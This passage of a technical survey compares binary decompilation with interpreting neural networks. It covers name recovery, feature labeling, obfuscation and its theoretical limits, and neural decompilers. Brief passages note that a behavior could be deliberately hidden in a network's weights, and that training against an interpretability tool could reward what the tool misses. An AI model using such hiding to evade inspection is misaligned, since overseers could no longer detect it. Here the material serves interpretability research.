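REBENCH splits names into words and accepts synonyms. If the original is `extract_trim_name`, the guess `get_file_name` earns credit for `name` and for `get`, as a synonym of `extract`. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of original words that the guess covers. Won and colleagues give this guess a generous 0.8 because they don't count `file` as a wrong word. The usual calculation would give 0.67.

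They tested seven open models with 13 to 15 billion parameters, after training them further on decompiled code. The table shows the best score that any model reached, first on unoptimized and then on heavily optimized code:

| Processor | Function names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|
| x86, 64-bit | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.06 |
| x86, 32-bit | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| ARM, 32-bit | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.14 |
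| MIPS, 32-bit | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.08 |

The models had been trained only on Ghidra's output. On firmware from real devices, the best score for variable names was 0.20 for code decompiled with Ghidra and 0.04 for code decompiled with IDA Pro, which includes Hex-Rays.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models recover names. Won and colleagues left out large commercial models, compressed the others to run faster, and limited the input to 1,024 tokens. The models also often skipped names or ran out of space before answering. VarBERT is much smaller but was trained on far more decompiled code, and optimization hardly affected its accuracy on new functions.

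Larger models do better, at least on familiar code. In an experiment in *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026), people and language models from around 2024 named functions in the same two programs, and the researchers judged whether each name meant the same as the original. For 13 functions that implement well-known algorithms, such as base64 decoding, the models were right 85 percent of the time and the people 66 percent. The paper calls this difference significant but prints a p-value of 0.4, probably a misprint. For 37 other functions, the models were right 57 percent of the time and the people 65 percent, not a significant difference.

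### Whether predicted names help the reader

Good names help people understand decompiled code. Pal and colleagues asked 27 students what 13 decompiled functions did. With VarBERT's names, the students answered 67 percent of the questions correctly and took 110 seconds on average, compared with 55 percent and 124 seconds with placeholder names. But the researchers had chosen functions for which VarBERT got at least 75 percent of the names right, so the students saw better names than it usually produces.

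In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) asked 40 participants, mostly students, questions about four functions. Participants saw each function as either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with names and types from DIRTY. The researchers did not select for good predictions. DIRTY's suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy or speed, although participants preferred its names to the placeholders.

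One of the functions, `postorder`, visits every node of a tree and calls a second function on each. Its third argument is extra data for that second function. DIRTY produced this (shortened, with a comment added):

```c
postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp) {
    ret = (e)(cmp, t);      /* the function it calls is e */
}
```

DIRTY put plausible labels on the wrong arguments. The name `cmp` and the type `cmpfn234` suggest a comparison function, but the code calls `e` instead. Nearly half of the participants who saw this version matched the arguments to the wrong purposes, while almost everyone who saw plain Hex-Rays output got them right. Participants who made the mistake said they had relied on the names and types, while those who avoided it had looked at how the code used the arguments.

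Misleading names can also slow readers down. On a question about another function, participants with DIRTY's names took three and a half minutes longer to reach the right answer. DIRTY had called one variable `ret`, short for "return value", although the function never returns it. Yang and colleagues also compared DIRTY's names with the originals using standard similarity measures, and found that greater similarity was not associated with better comprehension. So benchmark scores like REBENCH's may be a poor guide to how much a tool helps its users.

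Basque and colleagues had 24 experts and 24 novices reverse engineer two small programs. On one of the two, participants could ask a language model to rename things, summarize functions or answer questions. The researchers scored participants' written explanations for understanding and divided each score by the time taken. The model's help nearly doubled the novices' rate, to about the experts' level, but made no significant difference to the experts' rate.

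Names may not have been the main reason for the improvement. Participants who themselves entered more names, types and comments understood the programs better, but more entries from a model were not linked to better understanding. People usually work out what a function does before they name it, which they don't need to do when a model supplies the name. Participants who combined a model's summary with their own renaming also tended to understand faster. Wrong suggestions did harm here too. Three participants reported a security flaw that a model had invented, and they spent at least three times as long as average on the functions concerned.

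Today's strongest models may not need names to understand small programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, each working alone, the same two programs, which have only 26 functions each. Three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, understood both programs about as well as the best human participants. More informative versions of the code, including the original source, substantially helped the open-weight models but had no detectable benefit for the three commercial ones. With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

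### Labels for features that never had names

A weight file usually has names for its matrices, but a network's features never had names to strip. People can label a few features by reading the texts that activate them, but a large autoencoder has millions, too many to label by hand. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Bills and co-authors first proposed using a language model to label neurons this way, and the method has since become standard for autoencoder features too.

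*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical version. For each feature, a language model reads up to ten excerpts that activate the feature most strongly, along with others that activate it to varying degrees, and writes a one-sentence description. A second model receives only this description and new excerpts, up to 50 that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and predicts which are which.

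SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, scores a label by the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here *M* is the number of excerpts, $y_m$ is 1 if the feature is active in excerpt *m* and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the model's prediction.

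A label can score well and still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to the phrase "pursuant to", and its label is "legal language". Few randomly chosen excerpts contain legal language, so the label will separate active from inactive excerpts almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds a harder test, using excerpts that activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled. These might include contracts without the phrase, where the label would lead to a wrong prediction that the feature is active.

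Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts also hides how often it would produce false positives in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one excerpt in a thousand, and its label gives the right prediction for 90 percent of active excerpts and 90 percent of inactive ones. The label scores 0.9 on the balanced test. In 100,000 ordinary excerpts, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 active ones but also flag 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its positive predictions would be right.

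The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the labeling pipeline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) discusses shortcuts in the structure of the test data that can make it possible to score a label without reading it. A label's score is therefore hard to interpret without comparable scores for other labels from the same pipeline.

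Another approach is to write new texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature. This can expose a label that is too broad. For example, most texts about contracts would not activate the "pursuant to" feature.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features from image models with concepts that people had already marked in the images. They then checked the matches using pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, because a feature that represents that attribute should respond to the change. They found that giving an autoencoder more features can make the matches worse.

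### Names with and without an answer key

Debugging information provides the original version of every name in a program. Researchers can use these names as the right answers when they train a predictor on millions of examples and score it on new ones. The original name records what the programmer meant, though another name may be just as useful, such as `size` instead of `length`. For example, `fib` is the right name for a function that was supposed to compute Fibonacci numbers, even if its code contains a mistake.

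A feature has no such record, except in networks compiled from a written program, such as those Tracr produces. Otherwise, nobody intended the feature to mean anything, so its label can only describe what it does, and the only way to test the label is to check how well it predicts the feature's behavior. The annotations that Klotz and colleagues used come closest to an answer key, but they cover only concepts that people had thought to mark.

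When a readable program defines a variable, a reader can check a proposed name against the definition. The careful participants did this with `postorder`, and it also works for D-RASP. In the copying program, `a1` is a placeholder, but the line that defines it shows that `previous_token` would be a good name. The features of an autoencoder have no such readable definition.

Some features may match no human concept. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) notes that a feature will get a low score if it has no clear interpretation or if it is clear but has a bad label. Other features have an exact description but no everyday name. In a network that adds numbers modulo 59, one coordinate of a circle might be cos(10π*a*/59), where *a* is the input. The five inputs that activate it most strongly are 0, 12, 24, 35 and 47. A language model given this list might suggest the label "roughly every twelfth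 number", which would predict the strongest activations fairly well but miss the formula.

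## Obfuscation, deliberate and accidental

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Compiler optimizations also obscure a program's structure, but as a side effect of making it faster or smaller. Obfuscation usually makes a program slower and larger. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) notes that software companies obfuscate code to protect trade secrets, while attackers obfuscate malware to get it past security systems.

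This difference in purpose matters to decompiler designers. Nobody chose GCC's optimizations to defeat SAILR, but someone writing an obfuscator can study the available decompilers, pick changes they handle badly, and pick new ones when the decompilers improve.

### How obfuscators hide structure

An opaque predicate is a condition that always has the same result, but in a way that is hard for an analysis tool to detect. For example, `x * (x + 1) % 2 == 0` is true for every whole number `x`, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. An obfuscator can put the real code in the true branch and junk code in the false branch. A decompiler that does not detect that the condition is always true will output both branches.

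Obfuscators also replace simple instructions with longer equivalents. They may turn `a + b` into `(a ^ b) + 2 * (a & b)`, which adds the two numbers without carrying and then adds the carries.

Control-flow flattening removes the visible order of a program's blocks. This function adds up the numbers from 1 to `n`:

```c
unsigned sum(unsigned n)
{
    unsigned total = 0;
    while (n > 0) {
        total += n;
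        n--;
    }
    return total;
}
```

After flattening, it might look like this:

```c
unsigned sum(unsigned n)
{
    unsigned total, state = 7;
    for (;;) {
        switch (state) {
        case 7: total = 0;       state = 2;  break;
        case 2: state = (n > 0) ? 9 : 4;     break;
        case 9: total += n; n--; state = 2;  break;
        case 4: return total;
        }
    }
}
```

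Every block now returns to the same `switch`, so the control-flow graph looks much the same for any function. The values of `state` determine the order of the blocks, which an analyst can recover here by noting that 7 leads to 2, 2 leads to 9 or 4, and 9 leads back to 2. Obfuscators make this harder by calculating the next value indirectly and by adding opaque predicates that appear to lead to other blocks.

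Virtualization is a stronger form of obfuscation. The obfuscator invents an instruction set, translates the function into it, and ships the result with an interpreter. Decompiling the binary then yields only the interpreter, a loop that fetches and executes instructions, while the function itself remains a table of numbers. To read the function, the analyst must first work out what each invented instruction does and then write a second decompiler for the instruction set.

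A trained network has a layout similar to that of a virtualized program. The code that runs a transformer is short and readable, and everything specific to the model is in the weights. But a virtualized program executes one instruction at a time, each with a fixed meaning, whereas a weight rarely means anything on its own.

### Neural decompilers on obfuscated code

A neural decompiler uses a trained model, today usually a large language model, for the translation. LLM4Decompile is a well-known open family of such models. The LLM4Decompile paper reports that flattening and bogus branches reduced re-executability, the share of functions that compile and pass a set of tests, by more than 70 percent, and concludes that the models are unsuitable for obfuscated code.

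Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (November 2026). They took C functions from public projects and compiled them with the open-source Obfuscator-LLVM. The obfuscator added bogus branches to each function, substituted its instructions, flattened it, or split its blocks into smaller ones and then flattened it. This produced 362,647 samples, each paired with its source code. They trained a nine-billion-parameter version of LLM4Decompile on 287,790 of the samples and kept the rest for testing. No project contributed to both sets.

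The model received Ghidra's output for a function and wrote 100 candidate translations. A selector then chose one of them. One selector took the candidate to which the model itself gave the highest probability per token. Another ran the candidates and took the one that passed the most tests. The table shows how often the chosen candidate passed every test:

| | Most probable candidate | Candidate passing most tests |
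|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary code | 70.4% | 86.3% |
| Original model, obfuscated code | 58.1% | 79.5% |
| Retrained model, obfuscated code | 77.1% | 88.8% |

The second row's scores are 7 to 12 points lower than the first's, but the two rows are not comparable. The first leaves out 226 of 1,000 functions because none of their candidates compiled. Counting those as failures, as the other rows do, would lower the first row's scores to about 54 and 67 percent, below the scores on obfuscated code. Obfuscation is unlikely to make functions easier to decompile, so the two samples probably differ in difficulty, and the study cannot show how much obfuscation lowers scores. The benefit of retraining is much clearer, because the study tested both models on the same obfuscated functions.

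The right-hand column also overstates the method's performance, since the selector uses the same tests that are later used to score its choice. Analysts of unknown binaries seldom have such tests, so 77.1 percent is the most relevant score for them.

Mächtle and colleagues found more broadly that the model often writes a correct translation that no one can pick out from the other candidates. They tested this on ordinary code from HumanEval-Decompile, a benchmark of small C functions. At least one of the 100 candidates was correct for 92.7 percent of the functions. A random choice among the candidates that compiled was correct 68.2 percent of the time, and the most probable candidate was correct 73.3 percent of the time. Choosing the candidate whose control flow most resembled Ghidra's output did worse than random, at 58.4 percent, which makes sense because the model is meant to improve on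 that output.

The results of network decompilation should be easier to screen this way. Anyone with the weights can run the network on as many inputs as they like and reject every candidate whose outputs differ from the network's. A candidate that passes may still work differently inside.

The obfuscation in the study was fairly mild. All of it came from one well-known tool, the model trained on that tool's output, and none of it was virtualization. Real malware often combines several techniques, some of them undocumented. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested combinations of up to six. At the highest level, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 63 percent for preserving a program's meaning, compared with 58 percent for ChatDEOB, a model trained specifically to undo obfuscation. These scores measure similarity and do not show how often the code would run correctly. The general-purpose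 models tested are also well behind today's best. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) reports that success also depends partly on how complicated a function's control flow was before obfuscation.

### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

Everyday obfuscation relies on the analyst giving up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, notes that people regularly break it and compares it to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter of a message by a fixed amount. Cryptographers have asked whether an obfuscator could offer a mathematical guarantee instead.

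The most ambitious guarantee is that an obfuscated program should be a virtual black box, meaning that its code lets someone efficiently compute only what they could also compute by sending the program inputs and reading its outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proves that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

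The proof centers on two programs. Program *C* returns 0 for every input except a secret number α, for which it returns another secret, β. Program *D* takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run *D* on *C* and get 1, which shows that *C* is not a program that always returns 0. Someone who can only send inputs and see the outputs will almost certainly never try α, and so cannot tell the difference.

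Barak and colleagues extend this idea to a family of programs whose source code can be quickly reconstructed from any efficient program that computes the same function. No efficient method can reconstruct it with access only to inputs and outputs, except with negligible probability.

The theorem's reconstruction works only for programs built to allow it, so the result leaves open whether anyone can decompile other obfuscated programs. Black-box obfuscation does exist for some simple programs. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) mentions constructions for point functions, which give a special output for a single input. For example, an obfuscated password checker can accept the right password without revealing it to someone who reads the code.

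### What indistinguishability obfuscation would hide

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, which they defined for circuits (fixed arrangements of logic gates). It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that such obfuscation is possible if four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Two of them involve telling linear equations with errors from random numbers. The third concerns groups linked by a special kind of multiplication called a bilinear map. The fourth involves telling random bits from the output of a generator whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits. All four had a long history in other areas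 of cryptography.

The guarantee would not hold against large quantum computers. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) points out that quantum attacks break the assumption about bilinear maps, and no replacement based on equally well-founded assumptions is known. The method is also not practical yet, so nobody will find a binary protected this way today. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin writes that the mainstream constructions would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. A newer one, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions.

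In principle, though, if the four assumptions hold, no efficient decompiler can recover the original structure of every program. Two circuits of the same size might sort ten numbers by different methods. An efficient decompiler that always recovered the original design could tell their obfuscated versions apart, which would contradict the guarantee.

Such a decompiler might still produce some readable program with the same behavior. Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that meets the definition by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. All equivalent circuits of that size become identical, so no trace of the original remains. Yet the result could be quite simple. (This obfuscator is only a thought experiment, because finding the first such circuit would take far too long.)

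A separate and older argument rules out an efficient decompiler that always finds the simplest equivalent program. A circuit can check proposed solutions to a large puzzle, outputting 1 if a solution is valid and 0 otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, the circuit always outputs 0, and its simplest equivalent is `return 0`. The decompiler would therefore reveal whether any given puzzle has a solution. Deciding this for puzzles in general is the satisfiability problem, which no efficient algorithm can solve unless P = NP, and nearly all complexity theorists believe they differ.

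### Circuits inside networks

These limits apply to neural networks too, because a network can encode any circuit. With 0 for false and 1 for true, neurons that use ReLU can compute the basic logic gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{NOT}\ a &= 1 - a \\
a\ \mathrm{AND}\ b &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) \\
a\ \mathrm{OR}\ b &= 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)
\end{aligned}
$$

A network built from these gates needs about as many neurons as the circuit has gates, and one layer for each level of the circuit. A decompiler that worked on every network would therefore also work on every circuit, once the circuit was converted into weights. So if no efficient method can decompile all circuits, the same is true for networks. Weights can also, in principle, encode a circuit that has been deliberately obfuscated.

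Some of these results apply even to shallow networks. Barak and colleagues show that their impossibility theorem still holds for threshold circuits with a constant number of levels if, for example, factoring large numbers is hard. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, much like a neuron.

These worst-case results show only that some networks resist every efficient decompiler. They leave open whether training produces such networks. The same theorems apply to binaries, yet Ghidra still gives useful output for ordinary software.

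### Many weight files for one function

Without anyone's intent, a weight file also hides some structure through arbitrary choices. An MLP layer's hidden neurons can appear in any order, provided that the weights leading into and out of each neuron move with it. If the matrix $P$ reorders the neurons and $\sigma$ is the layer's nonlinear function, then

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^\top)\,\sigma(P W_1 x)$$

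because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and $P^\top P$ leaves every vector unchanged. *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation* uses the same step to show that *r* hidden units allow *r*! orders. For 32 units, that is about 2.6 × 10^35.

Neurons that use ReLU can also change scale. For any positive number *c*,

$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx) = \frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(cwx)$$

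A ReLU neuron with no bias, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes the same function as one with weights of 20 and 0.3. This does not hold for GELU, the smoother function used in GPT-2. Weight decay also narrows the choice of weights, because it penalizes the sum of their squares, which for a given product is smallest when the two weights are equal in size.

In some transformers, one can rotate the whole residual stream. A rotation $R$ replaces each vector $x$ with $Rx$, and every matrix that reads from the stream then undoes the rotation first. Which rotations work depends on the normalization. Many recent models divide the residual stream by a measure of its length, which a rotation does not change, so any rotation works once the scale factors for individual entries have been moved into the next matrix. GPT-2's layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which singles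 out one direction and so allows fewer rotations.

These changes affect some methods of analysis and not others:

| Method | Reordering neurons | Rescaling neurons | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two weight files number by number | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reading single MLP neurons | Same neurons, new positions | Same neurons, new scale | No effect |
| Reading single entries of the residual stream | No effect | No effect | Entries change meaning |
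| Sparse autoencoder on the residual stream | No effect | No effect | Same features, rotated directions |
| Exact translation into D-RASP | No effect | No effect | No effect |

D-RASP escapes the rotation because it uses only complete paths from one known set of labels to another. In the matrix that compares two tokens, the rotations cancel:

$$(RE)^\top (W_Q R^\top)^\top (W_K R^\top)(RE) = E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E$$

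Analysts can often remove the arbitrary choices from a weight file, or at least match them between two files. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers aligned the weights of two independently trained networks by reordering their neurons. They could then blend the two sets of weights without the sharp drop in performance that this would otherwise cause. Other researchers build models that take weight files as input and ignore the order of the neurons.

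The number of possible neuron orders is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to understand. A binary with 32 functions could also store them in 2.6 × 10^35 orders, but this makes little difference to decompilation, because a decompiler follows the calls between functions. Superposition is a much greater obstacle, because reordering or rescaling the neurons cannot separate features that share them.

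### Whether training acts as an obfuscator

Training arguably obfuscates by default. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs" and that programmers must work to keep a program out of that state. They do so because they and their colleagues will have to read the code again. Ordinary training penalizes only the network's error and perhaps large weights, so it doesn't favor a readable solution over an unreadable one that performs equally well. Networks can also spread one computation over several heads or keep two pathways that do the same job, much as an obfuscator adds redundant code.

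On the other hand, an obfuscator uses extra time and memory to confuse the reader, and training doesn't reward this. Junk code takes up capacity that a network could use to reduce its error. Some pressures in training even favor simpler solutions. Weight decay, for example, concentrated modular addition in fewer neurons. The three-line D-RASP program for the most frequent letter was also short and easy to recover, which a successful obfuscator would have prevented.

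The stronger argument against the comparison is that training does not normally adapt to the analyst's tools. Malware writers change their methods when decompilers improve, but a finished network stays the same as interpretability tools improve. Developers could lose this advantage if they trained a network to score well on an interpretability tool, because training would then also reward whatever the tool fails to detect.

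Ordinary training is therefore more like an optimizing compiler than an obfuscator, although a compiler, unlike training, starts from a readable program. Someone could also deliberately hide a behavior in a network's weights, and the worst-case results mean that no efficient method is guaranteed to find it in every network.

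## Neural decompilers and the data they learn from

Conventional decompilers rely on hand-written rules, while a neural decompiler learns to reverse the compiler from examples. Anyone with a compiler and enough source code can produce millions of examples for binaries, but nobody yet has a good way to produce them for trained networks.

### Learning to reverse a compiler

The basic method is to compile open-source functions and train a model to write the source code from the machine code. In 2018, Deborah Katz, Jason Ruchti and Eric Schulte tried this on snippets of C, using a recurrent neural network, a design from machine translation. LLM4Decompile (2024) started instead from DeepSeek-Coder, a language model that could already write code. One version reads x86-64 assembly, and the other rewrites Ghidra's output.

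In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) built a more recent training set from C functions in ExeBench, a large collection of functions that compile and run on their own. They compiled each function with GCC, both with and without optimization, stripped the binaries, and decompiled them with Ghidra. Pairing Ghidra's output with the original source gave them 1.35 million examples. The source half of each pair also declares the types and functions that the code uses, so the model learns to write code that compiles.

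The form of the input strongly affects how well a model decompiles. Kohli and colleagues tested Gemma 4, an open general-purpose model with 31 billion parameters, on 50 functions at two optimization levels. When the model received raw bytes, 6 percent of its translations compiled and passed their tests. The rate was 25 percent with assembly and 47 percent with Ghidra's C-like output. It was only 8 percent with P-code, the lifted notation that Ghidra uses internally, although P-code states everything the instructions do. Language models are trained on far more C than P-code, which probably explains the gap between P-code and the C-like output.

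### Choosing among drafts and repairing them

Neural decompilers can write clear code that is wrong. Shypula and colleagues give the example of a function that splits a number into two factors. LLM4Decompile's version looks tidy but leaves out the check that the factors multiply to the input. For 12, both versions return 4 and 3, but for 10, the original function returns 5 and 2 while LLM4Decompile's version returns 3 and 3.

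SK2Decompile (2026) splits decompilation between two models. One restores the function's structure from the output of a conventional decompiler, and the other supplies the names. SK2Decompile trains both on examples and then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher score.

Decaf, built by Shypula and colleagues, writes 32 drafts of each function, compiles them all and discards those that fail. If a draft compiles to the same bytes as the original, Decaf chooses it. Otherwise, a second model compares each draft's machine code with the original's and estimates how likely they are to do the same thing. On stripped, optimized functions from ExeBench, a single draft passed its tests 59.1 percent of the time, and Decaf's chosen draft passed 83.9 percent of the time. At least one of the 32 drafts was correct for 88.3 percent of the functions, so Decaf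 usually found a correct draft if there was one. The comparison assumes that the analyst knows which compiler and settings produced the binary.

In the same experiments, a well-configured Ghidra did almost as well without a neural network. Ghidra's default output passed the tests only 34 percent of the time, mainly because it often failed to compile. When Shypula and colleagues made Ghidra declare the types, functions and global variables that its code refers to, the pass rate rose to 80 percent. Decaf's output was closer to the original source, so its advantage over a well-configured conventional decompiler is more in readability than in correctness.

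Other systems revise their drafts. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own code. After each draft, the model receives a report of any compiler errors, crashes or wrong answers. In one example, a function that should return 3, 5, 7 returned 3, 7, 9, and the model used the mismatch to fix the formula in its next draft. The training penalizes revisions that make the code worse than an earlier draft. Agent4Decompile uses a general-purpose model without special training in three repair roles, for syntax errors, compiler errors and wrong behavior. Charles Cao's 2026 system lets a coding agent work on firmware by itself, checking the recompiled version against the original in a simulator.

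### Forty-five thousand test cases

Kohli and colleagues tested eight neural decompilers on the same functions in a systematization published in October 2026. They compiled 500 C functions from ExeBench for nine processor architectures at five optimization levels, with and without symbols, for a total of 45,000 cases. Every method based on a general-purpose model used Gemma 4. The table shows the share of functions that compiled and passed their tests. The O0 column is for unoptimized code and the O3 column is for heavily optimized code.

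| Method | Input | All cases | O0 | O3 | x86-64 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Ghidra output | 58% | 64% | 54% | 64% |
| FidelityGPT | Ghidra output | 35% | 42% | 32% | 39% |
| SK2Decompile | Ghidra output | 33% | 42% | 30% | 39% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra output | 26% | 32% | 25% | 32% |
| DeGPT | Ghidra output | 25% | 30% | 22% | 31% |
| SCCDEC | Assembly | 7% | 9% | 7% | 26% |
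| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 5% | 7% | 4% | 22% |
| Nova | Assembly | 3% | 4% | 3% | 22% |

Agent4Decompile led on every architecture and optimization level, but it had the advantage of access to compiler errors and test failures while it worked. Its repairs add defensive code, and its output scored barely better than Ghidra's on an automatic measure of readability, while FidelityGPT's scored much better. Stripping hardly affected whether the leading methods' code ran correctly.

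The first column makes the three methods that read assembly look much worse than they are. Their developers trained them on x86-64 code, where their scores come close to those of some methods that use Ghidra. On 32-bit x86, a closely related architecture, none of them scored above 3 percent. Ghidra translates code for every architecture into the same C-like form, so the methods that use its output perform much better on unfamiliar processors. Even so, Agent4Decompile's score fell to about 40 percent on two microcontroller architectures with a compact instruction set.

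Other languages were much harder than C. An AI model translated 50 of the functions into five languages, and Gemma 4 then tried to recover each one from x86-64 binaries, with one round of compiler feedback. It could write either the original language or C:

| Language of the source | Recovered in the same language | Recovered in C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | – |
| Go | 16% | 7% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
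| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

Most of the recovered C++ and Rust compiled, but in 80 to 88 percent of cases the test program could not call the function because its arguments or return type were wrong. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the logic was right. The compiler also adds a lot of code to Go and Rust binaries, for tasks such as checking array bounds, and the model could not turn this code into plain C.

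These scores are all for single functions, and ExeBench is old enough that the models may have seen its source code in training. Whole programs are much harder. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* used five conventional decompilers on 640 small binaries and let language models repair the results for up to 50 rounds. The best combination reproduced the original program's output exactly in 1.2 percent of cases. The choice of decompiler affected the results far more than the choice of repair model, and the decompilers lost some information that no model could restore.

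### Pairs of programs and weights

To train a neural decompiler for networks in the same way, researchers need many programs, each paired with the weights that implement it. The compiler in *Tracr* can generate these pairs by translating RASP programs into weights.

For the Cambridge master's thesis *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) generated hundreds of thousands of random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a model to recover each program from its weights. The model got up to 73 percent of the program's tokens right, but one wrong token can make a program compute something else. Baker's supervisor Lauro Langosco and co-authors also trained models to produce RASP code from Tracr weights, and to detect behaviors that someone had secretly planted in image networks.

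In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a decompiler on about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. It reads each weight matrix as a single token and writes the program one piece at a time, much as a speech-recognition model turns sound into text. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26 percent exactly, and 73 percent of its programs behaved like the original in tests. For example, it wrote `abs(x)` where the original had `x if x > 0 else 0`, which is equivalent there because `x` was a count and could not be negative.

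In a sample of 10,000 random programs, about 60 percent gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs as at least one other program in the data. Many of the test programs therefore probably computed a function that was already in the training data, and the model's score on new functions could be lower. Random programs also have no purpose, so a person can need several minutes to work out what one does. Collections of RASP programs written for a purpose are far too small to train on. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists two, with 121 and 86 programs.

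### Compiled weights and trained weights

The larger problem is that Tracr's weights look nothing like those of a trained network. Tracr gives each variable its own entries in the residual stream and writes most values as a single 1 among zeros, so nearly all the weights are zero. In a trained network, features overlap and nearly all the weights are nonzero. Baker notes that a conventional program could invert Tracr but would be useless on ordinary networks. A neural decompiler that has seen only Tracr's output may have learned little more than how to invert Tracr. It could then fail on ordinary networks, much as the assembly-reading decompilers in Kohli and colleagues' tests became almost useless when moved from 64-bit to 32-bit x86.

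Ghidra's output solves much of this problem for binaries by giving the model the same kind of input for every processor. An exact translation into D-RASP might do something similar for shallow networks, but the translation of a deep network would be too long for any model to process.

Baker tried to make Tracr's weights look more like trained ones. One version adds a learned matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, so that variables have to share them. Another trains a new network from random weights to match the Tracr network's output after every attention and MLP layer, as well as its final answer. The new network should therefore carry out the same steps as the program. But ordinary training supplies only final answers, so a network trained that way may learn different steps.

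Models can learn to infer some of what a network does from ordinary trained weights. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) retrained the final layers of an image network 60,000 times, each time to recognize one of 1,000 kinds of object. Atkinson then trained a transformer with 400 million parameters to identify the kind of object from the new weights, and it was right for 71 percent of networks it had not seen. To stop the transformer from relying on the order of the neurons, Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training data.

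This skill was narrow. Atkinson also trained networks to recognize two kinds of object, and the transformer's top two guesses were both right only 1.4 percent of the time. In another test, he scrambled the neurons in one layer, which should have stopped the networks from working. The transformer still named the object they had been trained on much more often than chance, so it must have relied partly on general statistics of the weights, which survive scrambling, rather than on what the network computes.

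### What the label says

One way to avoid compiled weights is to write a million programs, run each one to produce examples, train a separate network on each program's examples in the usual way, and label each network with its program. This would give a million pairs with realistic weights, but some labels could be wrong, because a network may have learned something other than the program that produced its training data.

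Atkinson ran a small version of this experiment with tiny recurrent networks. Some learned to accept any string of one or more a's, and others only strings with an even number of a's. Because the training strings had at most ten letters, a network could learn the second task either by counting in twos or by memorizing that lengths 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are correct. Either network would get the label "even number of a's", but the label would be false for the memorizing network, which could misclassify a string of twelve a's.

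In other cases the label predicts every output correctly but misdescribes the method. Addition modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so one can check a network on all of them. If it passes, `(a + b) % 59` describes its behavior perfectly. Yet the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied place numbers on circles and work with angles. A neural decompiler trained on such labels would learn to print `(a + b) % 59` whenever it recognized modular addition. Its output would match the network on every input, but the reader would not learn that the network uses circles and angles.

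More training data would not help. Random labeling mistakes would tend to cancel out over many examples, but here every network trained on the same task gets the same label, whatever it learned. The test set would have the same fault, so a decompiler that only recognizes tasks could get a perfect score. Comparing the recovered program's outputs with the network's on longer strings could expose the memorizing network, but no input-output test can reveal the angles.

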